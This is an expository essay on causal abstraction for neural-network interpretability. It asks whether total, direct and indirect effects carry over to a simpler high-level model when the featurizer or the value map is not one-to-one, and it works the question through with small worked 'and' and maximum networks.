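# Do causal effects carry over from a neural network to a simpler model of it when the feature map is not one-to-one?

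## Networks as causal models and the two maps that link them to an explanation

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model counts as a correct simplification of a more detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, use it to support claims that a network solves a task by running a particular algorithm. They write both the network and the algorithm as causal models, then match the network's activations (its units' values for a given input) to the algorithm's variables. If the match is good, changing an activation in the network should have the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

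A network's activations seldom correspond one-to-one with the values of a simpler model's variables. A layer of a large language model holds thousands of real numbers, while a variable such as "the subject is plural" has two values, so many activation patterns must stand for the same value. Many others never occur on any input and may stand for nothing. Researchers disagree about which causal claims still hold when the correspondence is not one-to-one, partly because they use "the feature map" for two different functions.

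The theory is older than its use on neural networks. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defined when two models of one system, such as a model of gas molecules and a model of temperature and pressure, agree about the effects of interventions. Beckers and Halpern thought this definition too permissive and tightened it in several steps in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then applied the strictest version to language models.

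### A network as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a list of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every mechanism. If the model has no loops, it has exactly one solution. A feed-forward network fits this definition. Its inputs, units and outputs are the variables, and its weights and activation functions determine the mechanisms. Researchers can also read and set all of these variables exactly, unlike those of a brain or an economy. The network written this way is the low-level model, L, and the simpler model offered as an explanation is the high-level model, H.

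A very small network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, is enough to show all the machinery. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input pair rotated by 20°. The network's answer is "true" when o is above zero.

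| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

This is logical "and". The obvious high-level model takes two truth values P and Q, copies them into intermediate variables V₁ and V₂, and outputs V₃ = V₁ ∧ V₂. It remains open whether the network contains anything that behaves like V₁ and V₂.

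A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant, and the model then recomputes everything downstream. On input (0, 1), setting h₁ to 1.34 gives o = 1.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.48, which changes the answer to true. In the high-level model, setting V₁ to true on input (false, true) also changes the answer to true. Giving a model an input is also a hard intervention, on the input variables.

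### Interchange interventions

The value 1.34 was arbitrary, and no input produces it. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, instead uses values that the network produces. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records some activations, then runs it on a base input while holding those activations at the recorded values.

Geiger and colleagues introduced the idea with addition in their 2021 paper. Suppose a network sums three numbers, x, y and z, and we hypothesize that it first computes x + y and stores the result at some location. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If the hypothesis is right, transplanting the value at that location from source to base should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They also built a network in which one unit holds x + y but has an outgoing weight of zero. A classifier trained to read the sum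 off that unit would succeed every time, but the transplant leaves the output at 6, which shows that the network does not use the unit.

For the "and" network, we test the hypothesis that the first hidden unit corresponds to V₁, using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the answer is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60, h₂ stays at 0.94, and o is −0.26, which is false, so the hypothesis fails.

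The hypothesis fails on that pair alone. The four inputs give sixteen pairs of base and source, and the network and the high-level model agree on the other fifteen. Researchers call the share of agreements the interchange intervention accuracy, which here is 94%. The hypothesis is false even though many people would be pleased with that score on a real network. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, treats high accuracy as support for a match on the pairs tested, but not as enough to establish an exact abstraction. The score also compares only outputs and, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, does not take into account the high-level model's variables, mechanisms or graph.

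### The featurizer

The hypothesis failed because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. Turning the hidden layer back through 20° separates them:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

On every input, y₁ now equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. A function that rewrites an activation vector as features like these is called a featurizer. To intervene on a feature, the researcher applies the featurizer, changes the feature, applies the inverse to recover activations, and runs the rest of the network. With the same base and source as before, the base features are (0, 1). Replacing y₁ with its value from the source gives (1, 1), which rotates back to hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28. The output is 0.08, so the answer is true, as the high-level model predicts. The network and the high-level model now agree on all sixteen pairs, whether the intervention is on y₁ or y₂.

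In trained networks, nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Geiger and colleagues proposed finding it by gradient descent, a method they named distributed alignment search. They tried it on a network trained to take two pairs of objects and decide whether the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. They found a rotation with 100% interchange intervention accuracy for the two intermediate judgements of whether each pair is equal.

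Papers normally require the featurizer to be a bijection, a map that pairs each activation vector with exactly one feature vector and vice versa, because getting from features back to activations requires an inverse. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic, uses "featurize" to mean an invertible rewriting, and Geiger and colleagues treat feature learning in general as the search for a "bijective translation" of the network. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, are the main exception in practice, because their decoders rebuild the activations only approximately.

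A rotation maps the hidden layer's two real numbers to two real numbers without losing any information, so the simplification happens in another map.

### The value map

Once the features are defined, the researcher sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups called cells, one for each high-level variable. Any leftover variables go into an extra group. Each high-level variable has a value map that turns the joint values of its cell into one value of that variable. In the example, the cell of V₁ contains only y₁, and its value map sends 1 to true and 0 to false. The cell of V₃ contains only o, and its value map sends positive numbers to true and all others to false.

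The value map for V₃ is many-to-one, since −1.80, −1.20 and −0.52 all map to "false". A fibre is the set of low-level values that map to the same high-level value. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that two values in the same fibre are indistinguishable in the high-level model.

A coarser explanation also makes the value map many-to-one in the hidden layer. Suppose the high-level model has a single intermediate variable W, equal to "P and Q", and copies W to the output. The cell of W is the pair (y₁, y₂). Its value map sends (1, 1) to true and sends (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) to false, so the fibre of "false" has three members. The featurizer is still an invertible rotation, so anyone who objects that the map is not one-to-one has to specify whether they mean the value map or the featurizer.

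Inconsistent terminology makes this harder to follow. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment map" for the featurizer, a learned bijection on activation space. Geiger and colleagues and Zaghw and colleagues use "alignment" for the cells together with their value maps. An "alignment" can therefore be very lossy even when the "alignment map" is bijective.

Some low-level values have no high-level value. The failed swap of raw hidden units left the hidden layer at (0.60, 0.94), which is (0.88, 0.68) in features. No input puts the network in that state, so there is no basis for calling V₁ true or false there. Geiger and colleagues build value maps for intermediate variables by running both models on the same inputs and pairing the resulting values. They leave the map undefined for values that no input produces. A map with such gaps is a partial map, which Beckers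 and Halpern's original theory did not allow. The map is also undefined at the forced value h₁ = 1.34, whose features are (1.58, 0.42). The network still produces an output there, but the high-level model has no corresponding intervention to compare it with. If two inputs produce the same activations in a cell but different values of the high-level variable, no value map exists and the proposed explanation is wrong.

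The leftover group holds the forgotten variables. Suppose the explanation drops V₂ and computes its output as "V₁ and Q", taking Q directly from the input. Then y₂ belongs to no high-level variable, and the explanation makes no prediction about the effect of editing it. Explanations routinely forget many more variables than this. In a network that Geiger and colleagues wired by hand for the equality task, the eight units of the first hidden layer form two cells of four, and all later hidden units are forgotten.

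They also prove that any combination of cells and value maps breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, bundling variables together, and merging values. Bundling can be undone because the bundle (y₁, y₂) still contains both numbers. On the value-map side, information is therefore lost only through dropping or merging, which can't be undone. The gaps in a partial map enter at the merging step.

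### The exact transformation equation

Put all the value maps side by side and they form one function, τ, from complete states of the network to complete states of the high-level model. A second function, ω, translates interventions: "set y₁ to 1" becomes "set V₁ to true". It is defined for interventions that set whole cells to values the value maps cover. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention I that ω can translate,

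τ(Solve(L under I)) = Solve(H under ω(I))

where "Solve" stands for the solution of the model. In words, a researcher can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention first and run the high-level model. Both routes must end in the same place.

Suppose the intervention I gives the network the input (0, 1) and sets y₁ to 1. The network's state is then x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1, o = 0.08, which τ maps to P false, Q true and V₁, V₂, V₃ all true. In the high-level model, ω(I) sets P to false, Q to true and V₁ to true. The model then computes V₂ and V₃ as true, so its state matches the one τ gives. The states match in all 36 cases that fix the inputs and either leave each feature alone or set it to 0 or 1, because o = 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ − 1.8 is positive only when both features are 1.

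An exact transformation whose τ and ω come from separate cells in this way is called a constructive abstraction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as central and perhaps paradigmatic, and interpretability researchers usually have this notion in mind. Sutter and colleagues note that its strict form requires the two models to agree on every compatible pair of interventions, not only on swaps, and that this includes pairs no source input would generate. They use a weaker version restricted to values that inputs produce.

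The equation does not require τ or ω to be one-to-one. Rubenstein and colleagues required every high-level intervention to have at least one low-level counterpart, and they allowed several because a one-to-one ω would limit how much simpler the high-level model could be. With the coarse explanation, "set W to false" has three counterparts in the network: setting the features to (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). The equation holds because the network answers "false" in all three cases. Merged values must have the same high-level consequences. This requirement on the network is called the abstract invariance condition, and a value map can easily violate it.

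### Total, direct and indirect effects

Most claims about mechanism describe the route by which an intervention affects the output, as well as the effect itself. For instance, a claim might be that the gender of a noun affects the next pronoun *through* a particular group of units. Mediation analysis, which interpretability researchers borrowed from statistics, splits an effect by route. Geiger and colleagues define its quantities with interchange interventions. Let the input change from x to x′, let Y be the output and let Z be the proposed mediator.

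- Total effect: Y on input x′, minus Y on input x.
- Direct effect: Y on input x′ with Z held at its value under x, minus Y on input x.
- Indirect effect: Y on input x with Z set to its value under x′, minus Y on input x.

Changing the input from x = (0, 1) to x′ = (1, 1) raises the output o from −1.20 to 0.08, a total effect of 1.28. The mediator is the first hidden unit, h₁, which is −0.34 under x and 0.60 under x′. If the input changes to (1, 1) but h₁ is held at −0.34, the output is −0.34 + 1.28 − 1.8 = −0.86, so the direct effect is 0.34. If the input stays at (0, 1) but h₁ is set to 0.60, the output is −0.26, so the indirect effect is 0.94. By this calculation, about a quarter of the total effect bypasses the mediator.

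When the feature y₁ is the mediator instead, holding it at 0 while the input moves to (1, 1) leaves o at −1.20, so the direct effect is zero and the total effect of 1.28 is all indirect. The table also gives figures for the high-level model, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and for the first hidden unit when the output is the network's true-or-false answer.

| Mediator and output | Total | Direct | Indirect |
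|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h₁, effect on o | 1.28 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Hidden unit h₁, effect on the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature y₁, effect on o | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Feature y₁, effect on the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| High-level variable V₁, effect on V₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of mediator changes how the total effect splits into direct and indirect effects, but not the total itself. For the answer, the high-level model's total effect is correct whether V₁ stands for the hidden unit or the feature, but its indirect effect is correct only when V₁ stands for the feature. The second row also shows that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. They do for o, which is a weighted sum, but not after o is cut off at zero.

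The value map can also hide effects. Suppose the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and W is the mediator. The high-level model gives zero for all three effects, because W is false for both inputs. This is correct for the network's answer but not for o, which rises from −1.80 to −0.52 entirely through the features that W summarises. Anyone relying on "no effect" therefore needs to know which output it refers to.

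The three effects also require different things of the maps. The total effect of an input can be measured by running the network normally on two inputs and comparing the outputs. Measuring a direct or indirect effect requires an edit that writes a value into the mediator. The high-level model specifies only which fibre that value belongs to, but the edit must use one particular member of the fibre, converted back into activations. If the fibre has many members, if the value map is undefined at the state the edit produces, or if the featurizer has no true inverse, the high-level description does not determine the result of the edit. If a high-level model assigns total, direct and indirect effects to a change from x to x′, which of them are also true of the network, for every low-level edit that the high-level description could refer to, when the featurizer or the value map is not invertible?

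## The case for requiring a one-to-one featurizer

Total, direct and indirect effects all carry over between a network and its features if the featurizer has an exact inverse. This holds for any network and any bijection, provided the researcher translates interventions as well as states. Geiger and colleagues prove the underlying theorem, which is the best reason for their view that features should be variables obtained through a bijection.

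### Translating the whole model

A bijective translation rewrites an entire causal model in new variables. Let T be a bijection from states of the network to states of the new variables. Let F be the function that takes a state of the network and applies every mechanism to it once. The translated model then has the mechanisms

F_T = T ∘ F ∘ T⁻¹

Reading from right to left, we convert the new variables back into the old ones, apply the network's mechanisms, and convert the result into the new variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a translation as essentially a relabelling of the original model.

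In the "and" network, T rotates the hidden layer back by 20° and leaves the inputs and output unchanged. The translated model has a simpler causal graph than the network because each input affects only one feature, whereas in the network each input affects both hidden units.

### Writing a feature back into the network

The network has no variable called y₁, so "set y₁ to 1" must become something a researcher can do to the hidden units. As before, the researcher translates the activations into features with T, overwrites the chosen one, and translates back with T⁻¹. In symbols, the edit replaces F with T⁻¹ ∘ O ∘ T ∘ F, where O overwrites the chosen feature and leaves the others as they are. Setting y₁ to 1 in the "and" network gives the hidden units new mechanisms:

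h₁ = 0.94 − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34 + 0.94x₂

Both units still vary with x₂, because y₂ passed through the edit unchanged. A hard intervention on the units would have cut them off from the input entirely. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a broader class of edits, called interventionals, which turn old mechanisms into new ones.

Now suppose the researcher kept the formula for y₁ and discarded y₂. A value of y₁ would no longer translate back to a unique hidden state. Every hidden state on the line 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = 1 has y₁ = 1, and o takes every real value somewhere on that line. To pick a point, the researcher has to decide what else stays fixed. The table shows three choices for the input (0, 1).

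| Held at its original value | h₁, h₂ after the edit | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| h₂ | 0.72, 0.94 | −0.14 | false |
| h₁ | −0.34, 3.86 | 1.72 | true |

So the effect of setting y₁ to 1 is undefined until we specify the remaining coordinates. A bijection specifies them, but they may not be the right ones. The pair (y₁, h₂) also determines the hidden state completely, so the second row comes from a bijection too, and its result differs from the high-level model's.

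Some papers write the edit in a form that seems to avoid the inverse. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, learn only k directions in a layer of n activations. If the rows of a matrix R are these directions, perpendicular and of unit length, the edited activation is

h + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h)

R turns n numbers into k, so it has no inverse when k is smaller than n. The formula still works because it starts from the whole original activation h and changes only the part that lies along the k directions. This is the same as applying a full rotation and editing only k of the n features, with the rest left unnamed.

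### Why the translation is always exact

A state v is a solution of the network when applying the mechanisms leaves it unchanged, so v = F(v). After an edit that overwrites a feature, the condition becomes

v = T⁻¹(O(T(F(v))))

Applying T to both sides cancels the T⁻¹ and leaves T(v) = O(T(F(v))). Since v is the same as T⁻¹(T(v)), we can replace T(F(v)) with F_T(T(v)), which gives

T(v) = O(F_T(T(v)))

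This is the condition for T(v) to be a solution of the translated model with the chosen feature overwritten. Applying T⁻¹ to a solution of the translated model gives the converse. The two sets of solutions therefore match under every such edit, and the exact transformation equation holds with T as its state map.

The proof relies on two properties of the inverse. First, if we write features into the network and read them again, we must get what we wrote, or the edit would not set the feature to the intended value. Second, if we read the features and write them back unedited, we must recover the original activations, or the procedure would alter the network even when we change nothing. Sparse autoencoders don't fully satisfy the second property, so Geiger and colleagues class them as approximate transformations. In their 2025 version of the "and" network, the output is true only if the two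 features add up to exactly 2, so almost any reconstruction error, however small, would make a true output false.

The theorem implies that effects carry over, provided the translation leaves the output variable unchanged. A total, direct or indirect effect is the difference between the outputs of two runs, and each run is a solution under some intervention. The theorem covers interventions on any set of translated variables, including those that fix the input and a mediator at the same time. The output of each run is therefore the same in both models, and so is the difference. If the translation did alter the output, for example by cubing it, it could be a bijection that preserved every state and still change the size of an effect. The condition is easy to meet in practice because featurizers rewrite only a hidden vector.

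The condition that interventions be translated too is easier to overlook. For the change from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the indirect effect on o was 0.94 through h₁ and 1.28 through y₁. These figures are consistent because raising y₁ from 0 to 1 changes h₁ by 0.94 and h₂ by 0.34, and the output adds the two changes. A researcher who reported 1.28 as the effect of patching h₁ would have translated the states but not the intervention, since that figure describes an edit to both units. Translation can also spread a concept across features that belong to other concepts, and Zaghw and colleagues work out which bijections are certain to avoid this.

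An exact featurizer also makes a failed test easier to interpret. When an interchange intervention gives the wrong output, the cause may be the choice of features, the cells, the value maps or the high-level model. With a lossy featurizer, the cause may also be damage to the activations when they are written back.

### Features that can be set separately

Mediation analysis holds one variable fixed while another changes, which makes sense only if the two edits don't interfere. Geiger and colleagues formalize this with an intervention algebra, a collection of edits that combine the way hard interventions do. Edits to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same variable must replace the first.

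Their example is setting one digit of a whole number. If we start with 4,271, setting the tens digit to 9 gives 4,291, and then setting the hundreds digit to 0 gives 4,091. Making these changes in the opposite order also gives 4,091. If we set the tens digit to 9 and then to 3, it ends up as 3. Even if the model stores the number in a single variable, the digits behave like separate variables, and we can convert between a number and its digits without loss.

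Flipping a bit fails the second rule, since doing it twice restores the original value. Edits to a neuron and to a feature that overlaps it can fail the first, because their order can change the result. On the input (0, 1), if we set h₁ to 0.60 and then set y₁ to 1 while holding y₂ fixed, the output is −0.11, which counts as false. If we make the same edits in the opposite order, the output is 0.08, which counts as true. An explanation that treated h₁ and y₁ as separate variables could not consistently account for the effect of changing both.

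Edits to the variables of a translated model are ordinary hard interventions in that model, so they always obey both rules. Geiger and colleagues therefore define modular features as variables that can be obtained by a bijective translation and that form an intervention algebra. Individual neurons, perpendicular directions and whole attention heads all qualify, and they regard any particular choice among these as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

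### Searching for the right bijection

Distributed alignment search looks for the bijection among rotations. The inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, so mapping the features back to activations requires no extra learning. The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated dimensions each high-level variable gets. Training repeatedly performs a distributed interchange intervention, which is an interchange intervention in the rotated coordinates, using one or more source inputs, and makes the matching swap in the high-level model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the two models' outputs closer together, while both models stay frozen. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many dimensions to give each variable.

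In Geiger and colleagues' equality experiment, the learned rotation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Their brute-force search over groups of unrotated units in the same layer of the same network reached at most 60%. These figures are for training data and the best of three runs, so they probably make the rotation look somewhat better than it is, but the gap is large.

Because a rotation discards nothing, researchers can find a group of features and then examine what it contains. Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. They found dimensions that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second". A second rotation within those dimensions isolated the identity of the first word with 97% to 98% accuracy, so the dimensions stored the two words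 rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the same check scored 51%, about chance, which suggests that the network stores the relation itself. Researchers could not run this check with a featurizer that kept only the yes-or-no value.

Even with an exact featurizer, there may be no simple high-level model that fits. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and applied distributed alignment search at each of its twelve layers. They could locate each number separately in the early layers, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, high-level models with separate numbers or partial sums were accurate on some interventions and wrong on others.

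Principal component analysis can also serve as a one-to-one featurizer. It finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. People normally keep only the first few components, but a one-to-one map must keep all n components of an n-dimensional vector, although the researcher may edit only some of them. The method doesn't use a high-level model, so someone has to match components to variables afterwards.

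*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that adopts the invertible framework, compared several featurizers on Llama 3.1. One test was to find the variable for a city's continent. Averaged over layers, distributed alignment search scored 75%, a learned selection of ordinary neurons 68%, a learned selection of principal components 62%, and the whole activation vector 53%. The framework treats all of these featurizers as invertible, so the differences in score must come from how well the features and the selection suit the variable.

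Geiger and colleagues also allow nonlinear bijections, because they don't want to assume that networks store every concept along a straight direction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* mentions features that correspond to an angle or a magnitude. Suppose two hidden units are at (3, 4), a state of length 5, and a source input puts them at (2, 0). Copying the angle and keeping the length gives (5, 0). Copying the first coordinate instead gives (2, 4). Angle and length together determine every state except the origin, where the angle is undefined.

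Normalizing flows offer a general way to learn one-to-one maps. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) describes them as specialised neural networks that are invertible by construction. One common building block splits a vector in half and adds a function of the first half to the second, leaving the first unchanged. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, however complicated the function is. Flows also keep the number of dimensions fixed (Máté, Golling and colleagues, *Flowification*, 2022), so they can't expand a layer into a much longer list of features the way a sparse autoencoder does.

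*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that made the requirement a practical one, because entrants had to upload both a featurizer and its inverse. One team added nonlinear steps to the training of distributed alignment search, which raised average accuracy for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. The organisers wanted more evidence that the network uses what such flexible methods find. Their concern has a theoretical basis, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network.

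### Discarding detail after the translation

The requirement applies only to the featurizer, not to the value map. In the account given by Pîslar and colleagues, a bijection first changes the coordinates, and the high-level model is then a constructive abstraction of the translated network. That second step may drop variables and merge values. Geiger and colleagues defend merging with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it did so because the target was crimson. "Red" is the better explanation, even though it carries less information, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

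Merging can also go wrong, as another of their examples shows. A network computes the larger of two positive numbers with three hidden units:

u₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

u₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

u₃ = x₁ + x₂

The network outputs half the sum of u₁, u₂ and u₃. The high-level model drops u₃ and merges all values of u₁ and u₂ into one yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. It outputs x₁ for yes and x₂ for no. Geiger and colleagues present this as a constructive abstraction, and the two models agree on every input.

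The network and the high-level model disagree under an interchange intervention. Take (2, 10) as the base and (5, 2) as the source. The intervention sets u₁ and u₂ to their source values, 3 and 0, while u₃ keeps its base value of 12, so the network outputs 7.5. In the high-level model, the variable becomes "yes" and the output is 2. The effects of changing the input from (2, 10) to (5, 2), with u₁ and u₂ together as the mediator, are as follows.

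| Model | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| High-level model | −5 | −8 | −8 |

The features here are the hidden units themselves, so the featurizer is the identity map and loses no information. The error comes from the value map, which gives (3, 0) and (1, 0) the same high-level value even though swapping one for the other changes the network's output by 1.

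## The case that many-to-one maps are harmless when merged values act alike

The high-level model of the maximum-finding network did not match the network because the value map merged values with different consequences. A defender of many-to-one maps can accept this and blame that particular map. If all the values in a fibre have the same consequences, the high-level model can ignore which of them occurred, and the effects it predicts through complete cells also hold in the network. This argument is the usual justification for leaving detail out of an explanation, and constructive abstraction makes it precise.

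### Which operations are safe

A constructive abstraction forgets variables, bundles variables together and merges values. Only merging can make the high-level model wrong.

Forgetting a variable is safe because we can substitute its mechanism into the variables that depend on it. In the maximum network, we can replace u₃ with x₁ + x₂, so the output becomes ½(u₁ + u₂ + x₁ + x₂). The output keeps the same value under any intervention on the remaining variables. The graph does change, because Geiger and colleagues link the parents of a forgotten variable directly to its children. Here, that adds arrows from the inputs to the output.

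Bundling u₁ and u₂ into a pair loses no information either, but it limits the interventions available in the high-level model. An intervention there can set the pair but not u₁ alone, so the model does not cover effects that pass through u₁ but not u₂.

Merging is different because the high-level model must use the merged value to compute everything downstream. The preprint by Geiger and colleagues has a small example of how this fails, which the journal version leaves out. The low-level model has a variable X, which is 0 or 1, and a variable Y equal to X + 2. A value map sends both values of X to "true" and leaves Y unchanged. The high-level model then has no single correct value for Y when X is "true", because Y is 2 in the low-level model when X is 0 and 3 when X is 1.

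The preprint's recipe for building a high-level model accepts a value of Y if any member of the fibre would produce it. It therefore accepts both 2 and 3, so the high-level model has two solutions, while the low-level model, where X is 0 by default, has only one. The exact transformation equation fails. A different rule for Y would not fix the failure, because any single answer is wrong for one of the two settings of X.

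### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim, in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), state the requirement that this example violates. Let v and v′ be two low-level states with the same translation, so that τ(v) = τ(v′). For a cell C, let f_C be the mechanisms of its variables and τ_C its value map. The abstract invariance condition says that for every cell

τ_C(f_C(v)) = τ_C(f_C(v′))

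If two states map to the same high-level state, the values each cell computes from them must also map to the same high-level value. The computed values may differ, as long as they fall in the same fibre. The original definition also holds random background factors fixed, but a deterministic network has none.

Exactness already implies that merged values act alike. Suppose two low-level interventions, I and J, translate to the same high-level intervention. The right-hand side of the exact transformation equation is then the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. This means that I and J leave the network in states with the same translation.

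The reasoning also works in reverse if the cells have a causal order and the value maps cover every value that arises. We can build the high-level mechanism for a cell by picking any member of the fibre for each of the other cells, using the network to compute this cell's value, and translating the result. The condition guarantees that every choice of members gives the same result. In the "X + 2" example, choosing 0 rather than 1 changes the result, so the construction fails.

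*Neural Causal Abstractions* also defines weaker versions for researchers who don't know the mechanisms. An interventional version compares only the distributions that interventions produce, and a conditional version compares only distributions in observed data. The conditional version can mislead. Suppose an input a, which is 0 or 1, feeds two hidden units that both copy it, and the output is their difference:

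h = a

u = a

o = h − u

The output is 0 on both inputs, so h = 0 and h = 1 seem interchangeable from observation alone. But if we set h to 1 while a is 0, the output becomes 1.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt studied a similar problem in 2015, for images that influence some behaviour. They group two images together when they have the same effect on the behaviour. Their Causal Coarsening Theorem proves that images which predict the same behaviour in observational data almost always have the same effect on it too. Exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as the cancellation in the example. This result is of some use to people who can only observe, but anyone studying a neural network can intervene on it, and so has little reason to assume that such coincidences are absent.

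*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) treats the condition that merged values act alike as a safeguard against merging too many values. It also gives a way to average over the values merged into one when the condition fails.

### Causes in proportion to their effects

The condition resembles the philosophical idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes the details that make a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest. In Yablo's example, a bird pecks at red targets of any shade. "The target was crimson" is too specific to explain a peck, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet target, and "the target was coloured" is too general, because the bird would have ignored a blue one.

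The abstract invariance condition enforces only half of this. It forbids merging red with blue, since the bird treats them differently, but it doesn't require merging crimson with scarlet. A value map that merges nothing always satisfies it. Proportionality is a reason to merge as much as the condition allows.

The limit also depends on how finely we describe the effect. If the bird pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson, "red" is still proportional to whether it pecks, but not to how hard it pecks.

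The maximum network shows how much the choice of merging matters. Its output depends on the pair (u₁, u₂) only through the sum u₁ + u₂. The condition therefore allows us to merge (3, 0) with (0, 3), and in general any pairs with the same sum, but nothing further. On every input this sum equals the gap between the two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. The proportional high-level model keeps the gap, D, and computes

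output = ½(D + x₁ + x₂)

The high-level model that Geiger and colleagues give keeps only the comparison, whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. (Their printed formula asks whether u₁ is at least zero, which is true of any unit that cannot go negative, but their text makes the intended question clear.)

With (1, 2) as the base input and (6, 1) as the source, the source run gives the pair the value (5, 0). If we put this into the base run, u₃ keeps its base value of 3, so the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 3) = 4. The model that only drops u₃ and bundles the other two units also outputs 4. Merging the values sets the high-level variable to "yes", so the merged model selects x₁ from the base input and outputs 1. The gap model sets D to 5 and outputs 4, as the network does.

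The effects of changing the input from (1, 2) to (6, 1), with the pair as mediator, are as follows.

| Model | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| High-level model that keeps the comparison | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| High-level model that keeps the gap | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Here the comparison model gets even the sign of both mediated quantities wrong. It would count as an exact transformation if interventions were permitted only on the inputs. But the definition of constructive abstraction in Geiger and colleagues also covers interventions that set the whole pair, and their example doesn't meet that definition. The network computes the larger number by adding half the gap to half the sum, rather than by choosing between the two numbers as the comparison model does.

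### Why all three effects carry over

When the abstraction is exact for interventions on mediators as well as inputs, the high-level model gives the correct total, direct and indirect effects. The proof does not invert any value map, so the maps can be many-to-one.

Suppose the input changes from x to x′. Let Z be a mediator with its own complete cell, let z be the value Z takes on input x, and let τ_X, τ_Z and τ_Y be the value maps of the input, mediator and output. Computing the direct effect requires a run on x′ with Z held at z.

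1. Run the network on x. By exactness, the resulting state translates to the state of the high-level model on input τ_X(x). In particular, τ_Z(z) is the value that the high-level mediator takes on that input.
2. Now set the network's input to x′ and its mediator to z. This intervention sets two complete cells, so ω can translate it one cell at a time. It becomes "set the input to τ_X(x′) and the mediator to τ_Z(z)". By the first step, this is the very intervention that the high-level model uses to calculate its own direct effect.
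3. Apply exactness to this second intervention. The network's output, translated by τ_Y, equals the high-level output.

The indirect effect follows by exchanging x and x′, and the total effect follows by not intervening on the mediator. Each effect is the difference between two outputs, so a high-level model that preserves the output's numerical value also preserves the size of each effect.

The proof does not require z to come from the source run. Every member of its fibre translates to the same high-level value, so the second step produces the same high-level intervention and the third step produces the same translated output. The result therefore holds for every low-level edit that the high-level description could refer to, provided exactness holds for all of those edits. If a researcher has established exactness only for activations that inputs produce, the guarantee covers only those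 members of the fibre.

The coarse explanation of the "and" network, whose only intermediate variable is W, illustrates this. To find the direct effect of changing the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1), we hold W at "false". Each of the three members of the "false" fibre gives o a different value, but the answer is always "false". The direct effect on the answer is therefore zero whichever member we use, as the high-level model predicts.

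### When the output map is many-to-one

The "and" network's answer is itself a merged value, since every o at or below zero becomes "false". In many language-model experiments, the network gives each possible answer a score, or logit, and the researcher likewise merges values by recording only which answer scores highest (the argmax). The third step of the proof then still guarantees the right answer, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the scores.

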